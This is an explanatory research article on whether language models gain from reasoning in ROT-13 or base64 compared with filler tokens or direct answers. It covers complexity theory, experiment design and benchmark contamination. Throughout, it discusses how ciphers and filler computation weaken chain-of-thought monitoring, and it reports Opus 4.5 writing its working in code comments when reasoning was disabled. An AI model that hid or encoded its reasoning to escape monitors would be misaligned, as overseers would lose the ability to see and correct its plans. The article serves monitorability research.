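# Does reasoning in cipher help a language model more than answering directly or writing filler tokens?

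## The question and the terms it uses

A large language model is a neural network that produces text in small pieces called *tokens*. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. The network produces each token by running once over all the text so far, and this run is called a *forward pass*. The new token joins the text before the next pass begins.

A language model can answer a question straight away or write something else first. The text it writes between the question and the answer is its *chain of thought*. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported that the largest models more than doubled their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, when they were given a few worked examples to imitate instead of examples that contained only answers. Newer *reasoning models* don't need such examples,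 because their developers train them to write a long chain of thought before they answer.

A model can also write its reasoning steps in a *cipher*, a rule that turns readable text into unreadable text, which anyone who knows the rule can decode. Does a chain of thought still help in that form, and does it help more than the same amount of meaningless text would?

Wei and colleagues open with a problem that will do as an example. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 of them for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? In their illustration the model gives 27 when it has to answer at once, and 9, which is correct, when it writes out the steps. An experimenter can put this question to one model under four conditions:

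| Condition | Text between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | (none) |
| Filler tokens | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 … 300 |
| Ciphered reasoning | Gjragl-guerr zvahf gjragl vf guerr. Guerr cyhf fvk vf avar. |
| Plain reasoning | Twenty-three minus twenty is three. Three plus six is nine. |

The *direct answer* condition is also known as the no-reasoning baseline. *Filler tokens* have nothing to do with the question. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) used rows of dots in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, and they also count placeholder Latin or the question repeated back as filler. *Plain reasoning* is a chain of thought in ordinary language. *Ciphered reasoning* is a chain of thought in an encoding that can be reversed to recover ordinary reasoning. Here the ciphered line decodes to exactly the plain line below it.

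### Two encodings

The cipher in the table is ROT-13, which replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, so that *six* becomes *fvk*. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying ROT-13 twice restores the original text, so the same operation encodes and decodes. The example spells out its numbers because ROT-13 leaves digits unchanged, and a calculation written as "23 − 20 = 3" would still be readable.

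Base64 works on the bits that represent letters in a computer. The internet standard by Josefsson (2006), *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, sets out the procedure. An encoder joins the 24 bits of three bytes, which in English text are three letters, splits them into four groups of six, and replaces each group with a character from a fixed table of 64 printable characters. For *six*, the bytes are 01110011 01101001 01111000. The groups of six are 011100 110110 100101 111000, or 28, 54, 37 and 56 in decimal, and the table gives *c2l4*. The encoding keeps every bit in order, so a decoder only has to turn each character back into its six bits and regroup them into bytes.

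Base64 is an encoding, not a cipher, but the difference hardly matters here, since ROT-13 has no secret key either. Josefsson warns that base64 hides a password from the eye but gives it no real protection. The two make different demands on a writer. ROT-13 always replaces a given letter with the same other letter, while in base64 the result depends on the letter's neighbours and its place in a group of three. For example, *foo* becomes *Zm9v*, which has no repeated character even though *foo* has two *o*s.

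In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained an open model with 70 billion parameters to write its chain of thought in ROT-13 and its answer in English. They had first tried prompts such as "Do not use English, only ROT13", but the open models they tried could not write legible reasoning in ROT-13. Any experiment of this kind therefore has to check *compliance*, the share of the reasoning text that is in the required cipher, because a model that switches back to English halfway through is no longer reasoning in cipher.

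Fang and Marks also found that their ROT-13 text took up more tokens than the English it came from. Models have single tokens for many common English words, but a ROT-13 string like *guerr* usually has to be split into several. The same reasoning in cipher therefore puts more tokens before the answer, which may itself affect accuracy.

### Why people read chains of thought

Developers read chains of thought, or have another program read them, to catch a model planning something it should not do. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why this can work. A model may habitually think out loud on tasks it could manage silently. Or the task may be too hard to do silently, in which case the text serves as working memory and must contain something the model uses. Reading the text is most useful when the model needs it, because a model that can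 do without the text can keep the incriminating part of its reasoning out of it. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for useful monitoring, including that hard reasoning requires the text and that humans can read it. Computation over filler tokens weakens the first of these, because the model no longer needs readable text, and a cipher weakens the second. The worry about the first is no longer hypothetical. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that the range of tasks its GPT-6 Astra can complete with no chain of thought "is greatly expanded". ROT-13 is easy to decode, so it would not obstruct a monitor for long, but researchers can use it as a readable stand-in for encodings whose rule nobody knows.

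### Three explanations for a gain

The *uplift* is a model's accuracy with ciphered reasoning minus its accuracy when answering directly, in percentage points. At least three things could produce a positive uplift, and they can act together.

The ciphered text may carry intermediate results. Once the model has written *guerr*, the ciphered form of "three", later forward passes can use that number and add six to it. This is the usual explanation of why plain reasoning works. Writing down intermediate results would let the model do *serial computation*, meaning steps that must happen in order because each depends on the result of the one before.

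The extra tokens may also help regardless of their content. At every token the network computes internal values that later tokens can use. More tokens between the question and the answer therefore allow more computation, none of which has to appear in the text. If this were the only benefit, a row of dots would help as much as reasoning in ROT-13.

Or the instruction to reason may change how the model answers. Asking for careful steps could lead it to imitate a more careful writer, a possibility that *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) raises in a footnote. It could also make the model more likely to draw on relevant knowledge. In either case, the answer might improve even if the model makes no use of the ciphered text.

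Wei and colleagues tried to separate such explanations for plain reasoning, using two large Google models, LaMDA and PaLM. In one variant, the model wrote only dots, as many as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem. In another, it gave its reasoning after the answer, so the prompt still contained worked reasoning but the model could not use its own written steps to reach the answer. Both variants scored about the same as direct answers on GSM8K, which suggested that the gain came from the written steps. Writing only the equation also helped little on GSM8K, but it did help on problems with one or two steps, where the equation follows easily from the question.

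Comparing ciphered reasoning with direct answers gives the total gain but doesn't separate the three explanations for it. Comparing it with filler of the same length in tokens roughly removes whatever the model gains from the extra tokens. The *net uplift* is accuracy with ciphered reasoning minus accuracy with filler tokens. An experimenter can isolate the effect of the instruction by asking for reasoning in ROT-13 and then forcing an immediate answer. If accuracy still rises above the ordinary baseline, the wording of the prompt caused the gain. Comparing ciphered reasoning with plain reasoning measures how much of the normal benefit remains after encoding.

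### Why direct answers are not enough as a baseline

A few years ago one could perhaps have left out the filler run. The dots in the 2022 experiment did nothing, and Pfau and colleagues cite similar results for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. But filler has helped some more recent models. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on tasks that included short systems of equations with made-up variable names. DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of the systems when it answered directly and 61% when there was filler between the question and the answer, even though it wrote no reasoning steps.

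In a hypothetical case not taken from the paper, the same model uses ciphered reasoning on the same equations and also gets 61%. The uplift over direct answers is 30 points, but the net uplift over filler is zero. The 30 points alone would therefore not be good evidence that the model can reason in ROT-13, because it may have used the ciphered text exactly as it used the dots.

A net uplift of zero does not prove that the text contributed nothing, because filler sequences are not all equally good. On a task where the model had to recall one number and add another to it, Brauer and colleagues found that scrambled counts and scrambled alphabets levelled off about ten points below dots and ordinary sequences. Ciphered text could also support hidden computation poorly, since the model has to work out the encoding as it goes. The model might then lose some of the benefit of the extra room but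 make up the loss with the results it writes down, so that its score matches the filler score. A positive net uplift still includes any effect of the instruction unless the prompt for the filler run asks for reasoning in similar terms.

### Why a sensible decoding is not proof

Decoding the text and reading it would not settle the matter, because a model can write a sound derivation without using it. The apple problem is easy enough that a strong model could arrive at nine before writing its first ciphered letter, and then produce a derivation that ends in nine. A model that needed every step could write the identical text. The text may also be incomplete, because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, some of the relevant reasoning behind an answer can stay inside the network.

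Results from the model that Fang and Marks trained hint at this. Their test questions asked for the capital of the state where a famous person was born or died, so the model had to identify the person and then the state. Its decoded reasoning named the right person 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time. If the grading was accurate, at least about one chain in ten reached the right state without first naming the right person, so a correct written first step did not lead to the second in those chains. Some may be lucky guesses, and in others the model may have identified the person internally and never written the name.

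Researchers can examine the internal states of open models. A common tool is the *logit lens*, which converts the network's internal state at a given layer into the token it most resembles. Fang and Marks applied it while their model was writing ROT-13 and found, in the middle-to-late layers, the English version of the word the model was about to encode. So the ciphered words do correspond to something in the network as the model writes them, but this doesn't mean that the answer later depends on them.

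Brauer and colleagues used the same tool to compare filler with plain written reasoning on the equations. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps, each intermediate value appeared internally just before the position where the model wrote it. When it had only dots, the values were spread across the dots, in the same order of layers as when the model answers directly. The two patterns look quite different, but they are averages over 500 examples of a single task, and Brauer and colleagues do not claim that the patterns prove the model uses two distinct algorithms.

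A more direct test is to change the reasoning text and see whether the answer changes. In the apple problem, an experimenter can cut the ciphered reasoning off after its first sentence and replace the final *guerr* (three) with *svir* (five). If the model relies on what it has written, it should now add six to five and answer eleven, but if it had worked out the answer from the question alone, it will still answer nine.

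## Serial and parallel computation: what each kind of token can add

Whether a model needs the *guerr* it has written depends partly on how much it can work out without writing anything. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, and the way information moves inside them limits how many steps in a row they can take between one token and the next.

A transformer is a stack of *layers*, dozens of them in a large model, and their number stays the same however long the text is. At each token, the model has an internal state, a list of numbers that each layer updates in two steps. *Attention* brings in information from the states at any earlier position, and a small network then processes the result. The state after layer 5 can therefore draw on the states after layer 4 at its own position and all earlier ones, but not on anything from layer 6 or above.

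Layer 10 thus can't use a result that first appears at layer 30, even at later positions. Writing a token avoids this limit. After the last layer, the network turns its state into a token, which enters the next forward pass at the first layer. That layer can then use a result that took the whole stack to compute. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. One token carries only about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 entries, but that is enough for a small number or a word.

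A dot also enters at the first layer, but it is the same dot whatever the network has just computed, so it carries no result from the later layers back to the first. Dots do give later positions more states to draw on, but the state after layer 5 at the three-hundredth dot has still been through only five layers of processing. The 300 extra forward passes don't allow 300 times as many steps in a row, because no pass needs the token that the previous pass produced. A computer that has the text in advance can run them all at once. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, write that filler tokens add "width and not depth".

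### Ten look-ups and six sums

Suppose a question contains a table that pairs each number from 0 to 19 with another number, in shuffled order, and asks where ten look-ups lead from 7. The relevant entries are 7→12, 12→3, 3→18, 18→5, 5→9, 9→14, 14→1, 1→16, 16→11 and 11→4, so the answer is 4. This is a serial problem, because each look-up depends on the result of the previous one. A model that answers directly might find 12 in one layer and 3 in the next, and if it has fewer than ten layers available, it runs out before reaching the answer. A model that reasons in writing outputs 12, looks it up, outputs 3 and so on, so each pass needs only one look-up, however long the chain is.

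Dots would not help with this method, but a quicker method can use them. Each of twenty dots can hold one entry of the table. In the next layer, a second row of twenty dots can combine the entries into two-step jumps, such as 7→3. A third row can combine those into four-step jumps, and a fourth into eight-step jumps. The two-step jump from 7 leads to 3 and the eight-step jump from 3 leads to 4, so about five layers could be enough instead of ten. The gain is still limited, because each doubling of the chain takes roughly one more layer and the number of layers is fixed.

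Some problems need no such trick, including one Pfau and colleagues used, in which the model must say whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Each digit is added separately, and only the last digit of each sum counts. In their example, the list is 01, 10, 73, 27, and the six pairs sum to 11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90. Adding 27 to 83, the sum of 10 and 73, gives 00, so the answer is yes. None of the six sums depends on another, so six dots could compute one each in the same layer, and the next layer could check every sum against the list for a third number that cancels it. A list of twelve numbers has 66 pairs and 220 triples, so it needs more dots but no more layers.

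### What the proofs establish

Theorists make this precise by comparing a forward pass to a *circuit*, a network of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, and its size is the number of gates. The class *TC0* contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. This means that as the input length *n* grows, the depth does not grow and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count. Multiplication and sorting are both in TC0.

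A single forward pass stays within TC0 as long as the model stores each number in about log *n* bits. Pfau and colleagues point out that adding polynomially many filler tokens does not change this, because the circuit gets wider but no deeper and its size stays polynomial. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved the converse, that a transformer of fixed depth can solve every problem in TC0 if it has enough filler. They describe a problem by a logical formula with *k* variables that stand for positions in the input, and give every possible assignment of the variables its own filler token, which takes *n* to the power *k* tokens. For triples in a list of twelve, this crude method would use 1,728 tokens, far more than the 66 pairs need.

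Written tokens add more, but only if there are enough of them. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer that writes a number of tokens proportional to the input length *n* can imitate any machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps track of a limited number of states. If the number of tokens can grow polynomially with *n*, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in *P*, which are those that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Li and colleagues use each written token to record the output of one gate, so a chain of *T* tokens can imitate a circuit with *T* gates, however deep it is. They also explain that very short chains add little because a wide enough circuit could try every possible chain in parallel. Ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1, for example, form only 1,024 possible chains.

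The table lists these results alongside those from *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025), which also covers models that store each number in a fixed number of bits. The class *AC0* in the middle column is TC0 without the majority gates.

| Text before the answer | Fixed number of bits | About log *n* bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Some of AC0, but not all | Within TC0 |
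| Polynomially many filler tokens | Exactly AC0 | Exactly TC0 |
| Polynomially many written tokens | Everything that polynomial-size circuits can solve | Exactly P |

Both increases in the middle column are proven. London and Kanade showed that filler adds computational power, at least if the model can have different weights for each input length. Written tokens add more, because no AC0 circuit can tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones, while a model that writes can keep a running tally.

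In the right-hand column, London and Kanade could not prove that filler adds anything. The step from filler to writing is also a conjecture there, because nobody has proved that TC0 and P differ. Most papers make the stronger assumption that TC0 ≠ NC1, where NC1 allows circuit depth to grow with log *n*. In September 2026, He et al. listed this as an open problem. AI has since settled other problems in the field, including the one described in *VP ≠ VNP*, a November 2026 post on the Computational Complexity blog. But that result concerns computing polynomials by addition and multiplication and does not separate TC0 from NC1.

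Neither column is clearly the better fit for real models, which store numbers in a fixed format, often 16 bits. For a text of 100,000 tokens, log *n* is also only about 17. The limits seem fairly robust because, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0. The constructions that show what transformers *can* do are more idealised. Merrill and Sabharwal, for example, let attention draw only on the positions with the highest score. Even when a proof shows that suitable weights exist, training may not find them.

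### What small models learned to do

Li and colleagues trained small transformers to compute the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of five objects, a serial problem if TC0 ≠ NC1. Models that wrote down each intermediate arrangement solved it. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing among five options. The models that wrote out steps also had all the intermediate results in their training data, which could have explained their advantage. To test this, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without feeding them back in as text. Those models did much worse, which suggests that the advantage comes from reading the results back.

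He and colleagues ran a similar test with filler, on a task with 60 possible answers. Small models that had learned to write out the steps answered correctly at every length, up to 128 rearrangements. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the finished steps, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

In the same study, models trained without a chain, which had to answer in a single pass, kept track of about 8 rearrangements with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. That is far more than one step per layer, so these networks must combine several steps at once, much as the doubling trick does for look-ups.

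Their results for larger models are harder to interpret. They gave the same task in words to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. With its full chain of thought, the largest solved 62% of problems with four rearrangements, but no model got above 3% with filler or with no chain. A network that deep should easily be able to handle four steps. The models did equally badly on a version of the task that lies in TC0, where lack of depth can't be the reason. They had probably never learned to do the task without writing out the steps.

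In 2024, Pfau and colleagues tested whether filler could help at all, and found that learning was the main obstacle for filler too. They trained four-layer models with 34 million parameters on the triples task. Lists of six numbers were easy with or without dots as filler. On lists of twelve, models with dots reached 100% accuracy, while models that answered directly reached 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data.

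In their second task, the model had to count the pairs in a list that sum to zero. Every digit had been shifted by a hidden amount, and only the last token of the question revealed the shift, so the model could not start on the pairs until it had read that token. Repeating the list afterwards as filler gave the model more positions where it could undo the shift. The best of five runs scored 78.7% with direct answers, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with a chain of thought. Filler thus improved on direct answers by 14.9 percentage points, compared with 16.4 for a chain of thought.

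The dots helped on the triples task only when half of the training examples showed the pair sums written out, in a form where no sum depended on another. Models trained on dots alone scored about 71% on lists of fourteen, the same as models that answered directly. Pfau and colleagues also tried training on chains in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they usually do when people reason, and in eight of nine runs the models did not learn to use the dots. They concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, but that later ones might. DeepSeek V3 has since done so on some tasks.

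London and Kanade got a similar result with two-layer models trained to say whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, a problem in TC0. Without filler, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits, while one filler token per bit kept it high for much longer strings. Attention only reaches backwards, so without filler only the last position can use the whole string, and filler adds more positions that can. These models, too, needed extra help in training, in this case labels that specified what to compute at each filler token.

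### What this predicts for ciphers

Written reasoning adds depth because each token depends on what the network has just computed, and a reversible cipher preserves that dependence. In ROT-13, *three* becomes *guerr*, which identifies the number just as exactly. He and colleagues note that their theorems don't require the chain to be readable. Decoding ROT-13 also takes few layers, since every letter has a fixed replacement and a network can process all the letters of a word in parallel. With a few extra layers for decoding and encoding, a transformer could therefore do in ROT-13 whatever it does in plain English. Those layers don't affect the formal results, which treat any fixed number of layers as constant.

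A real model has a fixed number of layers in which to decode what it has read, take the next step and encode the result. A model with 40 layers might need five to decode and five to encode, leaving 30 for the step itself. If each written step is a single look-up, 30 layers are ample and the cipher does no harm. But if the model's plain reasoning skips so much between sentences that a step takes 35 layers, the ciphered version will fail unless the model writes smaller steps. This loss should therefore depend on how hard the individual steps are, not on how many there are.

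Long chains have a different problem because encoding mistakes accumulate. If a model encodes each of 100 intermediate results correctly 99% of the time and doesn't correct its errors, all 100 will be right in only 37% of chains. At 99.9% accuracy, the figure is 90%. Base64 probably makes such errors more likely than ROT-13 does, because the model must track each letter's position in its group of three. Splitting *guerr* into several tokens also adds work, because later passes must recombine them.

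How much this matters will depend on training. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) taught models to reason in a reserved vocabulary of new tokens that mean nothing to a human reader. The models performed about as well as with ordinary written reasoning, while using up to 11.6 times fewer tokens. The new tokens were useless at first, and the models had to learn to use them from worked reasoning in English before reinforcement learning could help them improve. An unreadable code can evidently support reasoning, but a model that has seen little ROT-13 may not benefit much from it without practice. The comparison is imperfect, because these models developed their own use of the tokens, whereas ROT-13 prescribes every letter.

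The theory predicts that filler will add little to direct answers on a serial problem too long for one pass. Ciphered reasoning should beat filler on such a problem if the model can encode reliably, but would normally fall short of plain reasoning. On a parallel problem, a model that has learned to use filler may do as well with dots as with ciphered reasoning, or better, since it doesn't have to use layers for the cipher. The net uplift could then be zero or negative, even for a model fluent in ROT-13.

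### Short problems and looped models

All the limits above concern problems that keep growing while the model stays the same, so they cannot be used to predict the length at which a given model will fail. If eight layers can track 110 rearrangements after suitable training, one pass of a large model may well be enough for a problem as short as the apple one, and then none of the four conditions would differ much. Li and colleagues suggest that their theory explains why dots did not help on GSM8K in Wei and colleagues' experiment. But those problems are short too, so the dots may have failed to help because the models had not learned to use them.

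Some newer designs also change how much a model can do per token. A *looped transformer* runs a block of its layers several times before it produces a token. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that with filler and about log *n* loops, such a model can determine whether a path connects two points in a network, which most theorists believe is outside TC0. The look-up example gives an idea of why this works: the dots hold the jumps, and each loop can double their length. More loops allow deeper circuits. *Looped Transformers* (2026) also describes filler as workspace and loops as sequential depth.

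But the number of loops has to grow with the problem. A model that always loops four times is a deeper transformer with a fixed limit, and He and colleagues show that the same holds for models that pass a list of numbers, instead of a word, from one step to the next. If the number of loops does grow, filler could help even with quite serial questions, so a smaller gap between filler and ciphered reasoning would not mean that the model was worse at using the cipher.

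## Choosing the questions and measuring direct answers

A strong current model would probably answer the apple problem correctly under all four conditions, so it is useless for comparing them. The comparison needs questions that the model often gets wrong when it answers directly and usually gets right when it reasons in plain language. The difference between those two scores is the uplift from plain reasoning, and it is the *gap* that ciphered reasoning might close.

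If a model scores no higher with plain reasoning than with direct answers, its result with ciphered reasoning is ambiguous. A model that scores 96% with direct answers, plain reasoning and ROT-13 reasoning may have reasoned well in ROT-13, or it may have ignored everything it wrote. A very small gap between direct answers and plain reasoning is nearly as bad, because the *recovered share* is the uplift of ciphered reasoning divided by the uplift of plain reasoning. When the divisor is close to zero, a small chance difference in scores can look like a huge effect.

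Such questions were hard to find in 2023. Lanham and colleagues picked eight multiple-choice tests on which they expected reasoning to help, and gave them to a model with 175 billion parameters:

| Test | Direct answer | Plain reasoning | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 15.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 4.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 3.8 |
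| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 2.3 |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam) | 42% | 43% | 1.0 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 71% | 66% | −4.7 |

Only AQuA has a gap large enough to use. One extra point in the ciphered run would change the recovered share by about 6.5 percentage points on AQuA, but by 130 on ARC Easy.

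ARC Easy left no room for improvement. On LogiQA, the model was wrong more than half the time even with plain reasoning, so there was little benefit for a cipher to preserve. On HellaSwag, reasoning lowered the score, so it would be meaningless to calculate what share of the benefit a cipher recovered. Even AQuA is not ideal, because guessing among its five options gives 20% and plain reasoning still failed on most of the questions.

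### Two sets with a wide gap

Problems with several steps of calculation produce much wider gaps in newer models. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) built two sets of these problems.

The first set, Gen-Arithmetic, consists of 3,000 problems that a program generated from whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each has five to seven operations, as in this one:

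(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

The double slash means division rounded down. −35 × 23 is −805, dividing by 30 and rounding down gives −27, and multiplying by −68 gives 1,836. Subtracting that from −65 gives −1,901. The first bracket is 133, so the answer is 2,034. Five of the six operations must be done in sequence, and only the first bracket can be computed in parallel.

The second set, Easy-Comp-Math, has 907 mostly easy competition problems. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle-school pupils, and most of the others come from Hungarian high-school competitions. One problem is to count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five and the next has three, so there are 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 ways. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got this right without writing any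 steps, in a run where the prompt repeated the problem five times. In the same run, it failed to give the number of three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11, which is eight.

Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of Easy-Comp-Math when it answered directly with each problem shown once, and 90.6% when it could use up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. This 45.4-point gap is three times the gap on AQuA. With a gap this large, a chance difference of one point in accuracy would change the share of the gap recovered by only about 2 percentage points.

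Some of the remaining errors are probably in the answer key. Opus 4.5 extracted the problems from PDF files without serious checks, and Greenblatt thinks fewer than 98% of the listed answers may be right. But the model solved 97.6% of the easier problems with reasoning, so wrong entries can't be very common, at least among those.

The gap depends on both the model and the question set. On the same 907 problems, Claude Haiku 3 scored 9.7% with direct answers, Sonnet 4 scored 30.2% and Opus 4 scored 37.0%. A weak model has more room to improve, but it may be unable to write the cipher or to solve the problems even when reasoning in plain language.

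Both sets also have a drawback for experiments with ROT-13, which leaves digits readable. The experimenter has to either use base64, which encodes digits too, or make the model spell out its numbers. If the model spells out numbers in cipher, it should also do so in plain reasoning. Otherwise the comparison can't separate the difficulty of the cipher from the difficulty of doing arithmetic in words.

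### Signs that the model remembers the answers

Greenblatt assembled a new set of competition problems because the obvious older sets suffered from *contamination*, meaning that the training data had included the problems and their answers. Opus 4.5 scored 80% to 90% with direct answers on past problems from two American competitions, the AMC and the AIME, and on MATH, a widely used collection. A high score alone could mean that the model is good at mental arithmetic. The solve rate revealed the contamination because it had no relation to difficulty. A model should fail more often on harder problems if it works out the answers, but not if it remembers them.

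On Easy-Comp-Math, the solve rate fell smoothly as the problems got harder. Greenblatt still guesses that most of the problems are in the training data, though probably without their answers.

I would be wrong to treat a smooth fall as proof of a clean set, and here is why in numbers.

Suppose a model has memorised a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, and that its solve rate on the others falls from 80% for the easiest to 10% for the hardest. Its overall solve rate then falls from 84% to 28%, which still looks like the decline expected without memorisation. The memorisation is easier to detect on the hardest problems, because the score would stay at or above 20% however hard they were.

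The difficulty ratings are also a weak point because they came from Opus 4.5 itself, which may rate a problem as hard for the same reason that it fails to solve it. A flat line close to 100% may only mean that all the problems are too easy.

Generated problems largely avoid contamination. Even six numbers between −99 and 99 allow more than 60 trillion combinations before the program chooses any operations, so hardly any of the 3,000 expressions can have been in the training data. Contamination matters more here than in an ordinary test of ability because it raises the direct score and narrows the gap, and because a model that has memorized an answer can produce it after any text, whether ROT-13 or dots.

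### Making the model answer at once

A direct score is a fair baseline only if the model writes nothing before its answer. Reasoning models write out their reasoning by default, so the experimenter has to switch it off. If a model has no setting for this, a low reasoning level and a firm instruction to answer directly may be enough. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a run that used this method ("no-CoT" is short for "no chain of thought").

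In that September 2026 post, the system prompt told the model it was in "immediate-recall mode" and had to give its answer as the first token. The model used no hidden reasoning tokens. Outside experimenters usually have to rely on the developer's token count to check this.

The direct-answer test also has to exclude tools, because a model can use them to write out its reasoning. With its reasoning switched off but a Python tool available, Opus 4.5 has written its working in long comments inside programs that print something trivial.

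Greenblatt's prompt asks for only the number and then gives the problem. With Anthropic's models, the experimenter can also *prefill* the reply, which means writing its first word and having the model continue from there. Greenblatt prefilled "Answer:". This prevents an introduction, but the model can still write out its working, such as "133 plus 1,901, which makes", so the reply also needs a tight length limit. Other developers' models did not allow prefilling, so Greenblatt put "Answer:" at the end of the question instead, which suggests how to start the reply but doesn't force the model to start that way.

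The order of the prompt matters too, because any text between the problem and the answer can act as filler. Greenblatt puts the instructions before the problem, so only a few tokens come between it and the answer.

Ten examples precede the real question, each giving a problem from the same set and only its answer. They show the model the format, but the model may also learn something about the problems from them. If the ciphered run uses fewer or different examples, that could account for part of the measured difference. All four conditions should therefore use the same ten problems, changing only the text before each answer, and none of the ten should count towards the score.

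The last step is to search the replies for stray text. Dropping the replies that contain working would bias the score, because a model is more likely to write out working when a problem is hard. Say a model gives bare answers to 80 of 100 questions, 40 of them correct, and writes out some working for the other 20. Dropping those 20 gives a score of 50%, while counting them as failures gives 40%. Running those 20 questions again with a tighter limit is better than either. The search can miss working inside the answer. A model that writes 2034 one digit at a time gets four forward passes, and a long list given as an answer could hold intermediate results.

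A direct-answer prompt can also be too strict. A model that has learned to reason at length may do badly when an unfamiliar instruction forces it to answer instantly, and the ciphered run would then look good only because its prompt was less awkward. The GPT-6 Astra run used a different prompt from earlier runs on other models because the new prompt brought out more of the model's ability to answer directly. An experimenter should try several direct prompts on questions not used in the main test and keep the one with the highest score.

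### A baseline that keeps rising

In 2022, writing out the steps more than doubled accuracy on GSM8K. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could answer 97% of GSM1k, a newer set of similar questions, without writing any steps, so reasoning could add at most three percentage points.

One way to track this ability is the *time horizon*, which is how long a person needs to solve problems that the model gets right 50% of the time. In December 2025, Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* put Opus 4.5's horizon for direct answers at 3.5 minutes and estimated that the horizon was doubling every nine months. The human times are rough because Opus 4.5 estimated how long a typical AIME qualifier would need.

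That trend would have given about seven minutes by September 2026, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar jump on maths problems. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed problems of six minutes at most. The institute's full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

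The estimate for Astra is so wide partly because the old questions are now too easy to measure its ability precisely. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. Its estimated horizon was 2.5 hours when calculated from only the 31 benchmarks with short answers. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with much longer tasks, and assuming Astra would score zero on them, reduced the estimate to 19 minutes.

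Astra also made no mistakes on chains of up to ten look-ups, so a problem like the one with the shuffled table no longer shows a gap between direct answers and written reasoning. On a set of 897 competition problems it scored 77%. The set is probably Easy-Comp-Math, because it is labelled "ryan_math" and removing ten examples from Greenblatt's 907 leaves 897. If so, the gap has shrunk from 45 points for Opus 4.5 to at most 23 for Astra.

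How long a question takes people is still a poor guide to whether it will work. Astra's horizon was at least 15 minutes on the competition problems but about half a minute or less on KenKen, a number puzzle. It solved only 15% of the KenKen puzzles and 31% of the sudokus. Puzzles like these may still leave a wide gap, provided the model can solve them with plain reasoning.

Much of the rise seems to come from *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in large amounts of text. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain those predictions are. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a chain of thought.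 Some changes in architecture also improved this reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also reports a strong correlation with perplexity, and cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer. If that is true, the looping could help explain Astra's perfect score on the look-ups.

Progress of this kind can be uneven. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's perplexity figures as changing little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improving sharply up to GPT-6.2. Differences in how the models split text into tokens may distort the comparison. Perplexity also does not fully explain gains in direct accuracy, which rose on Greenblatt's arithmetic from 15.7% for GPT-5.1 to 25.0% for GPT-5.2, before the sharp improvement in perplexity began. A question set that suited one model may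 therefore be too easy for its successor a few months later.
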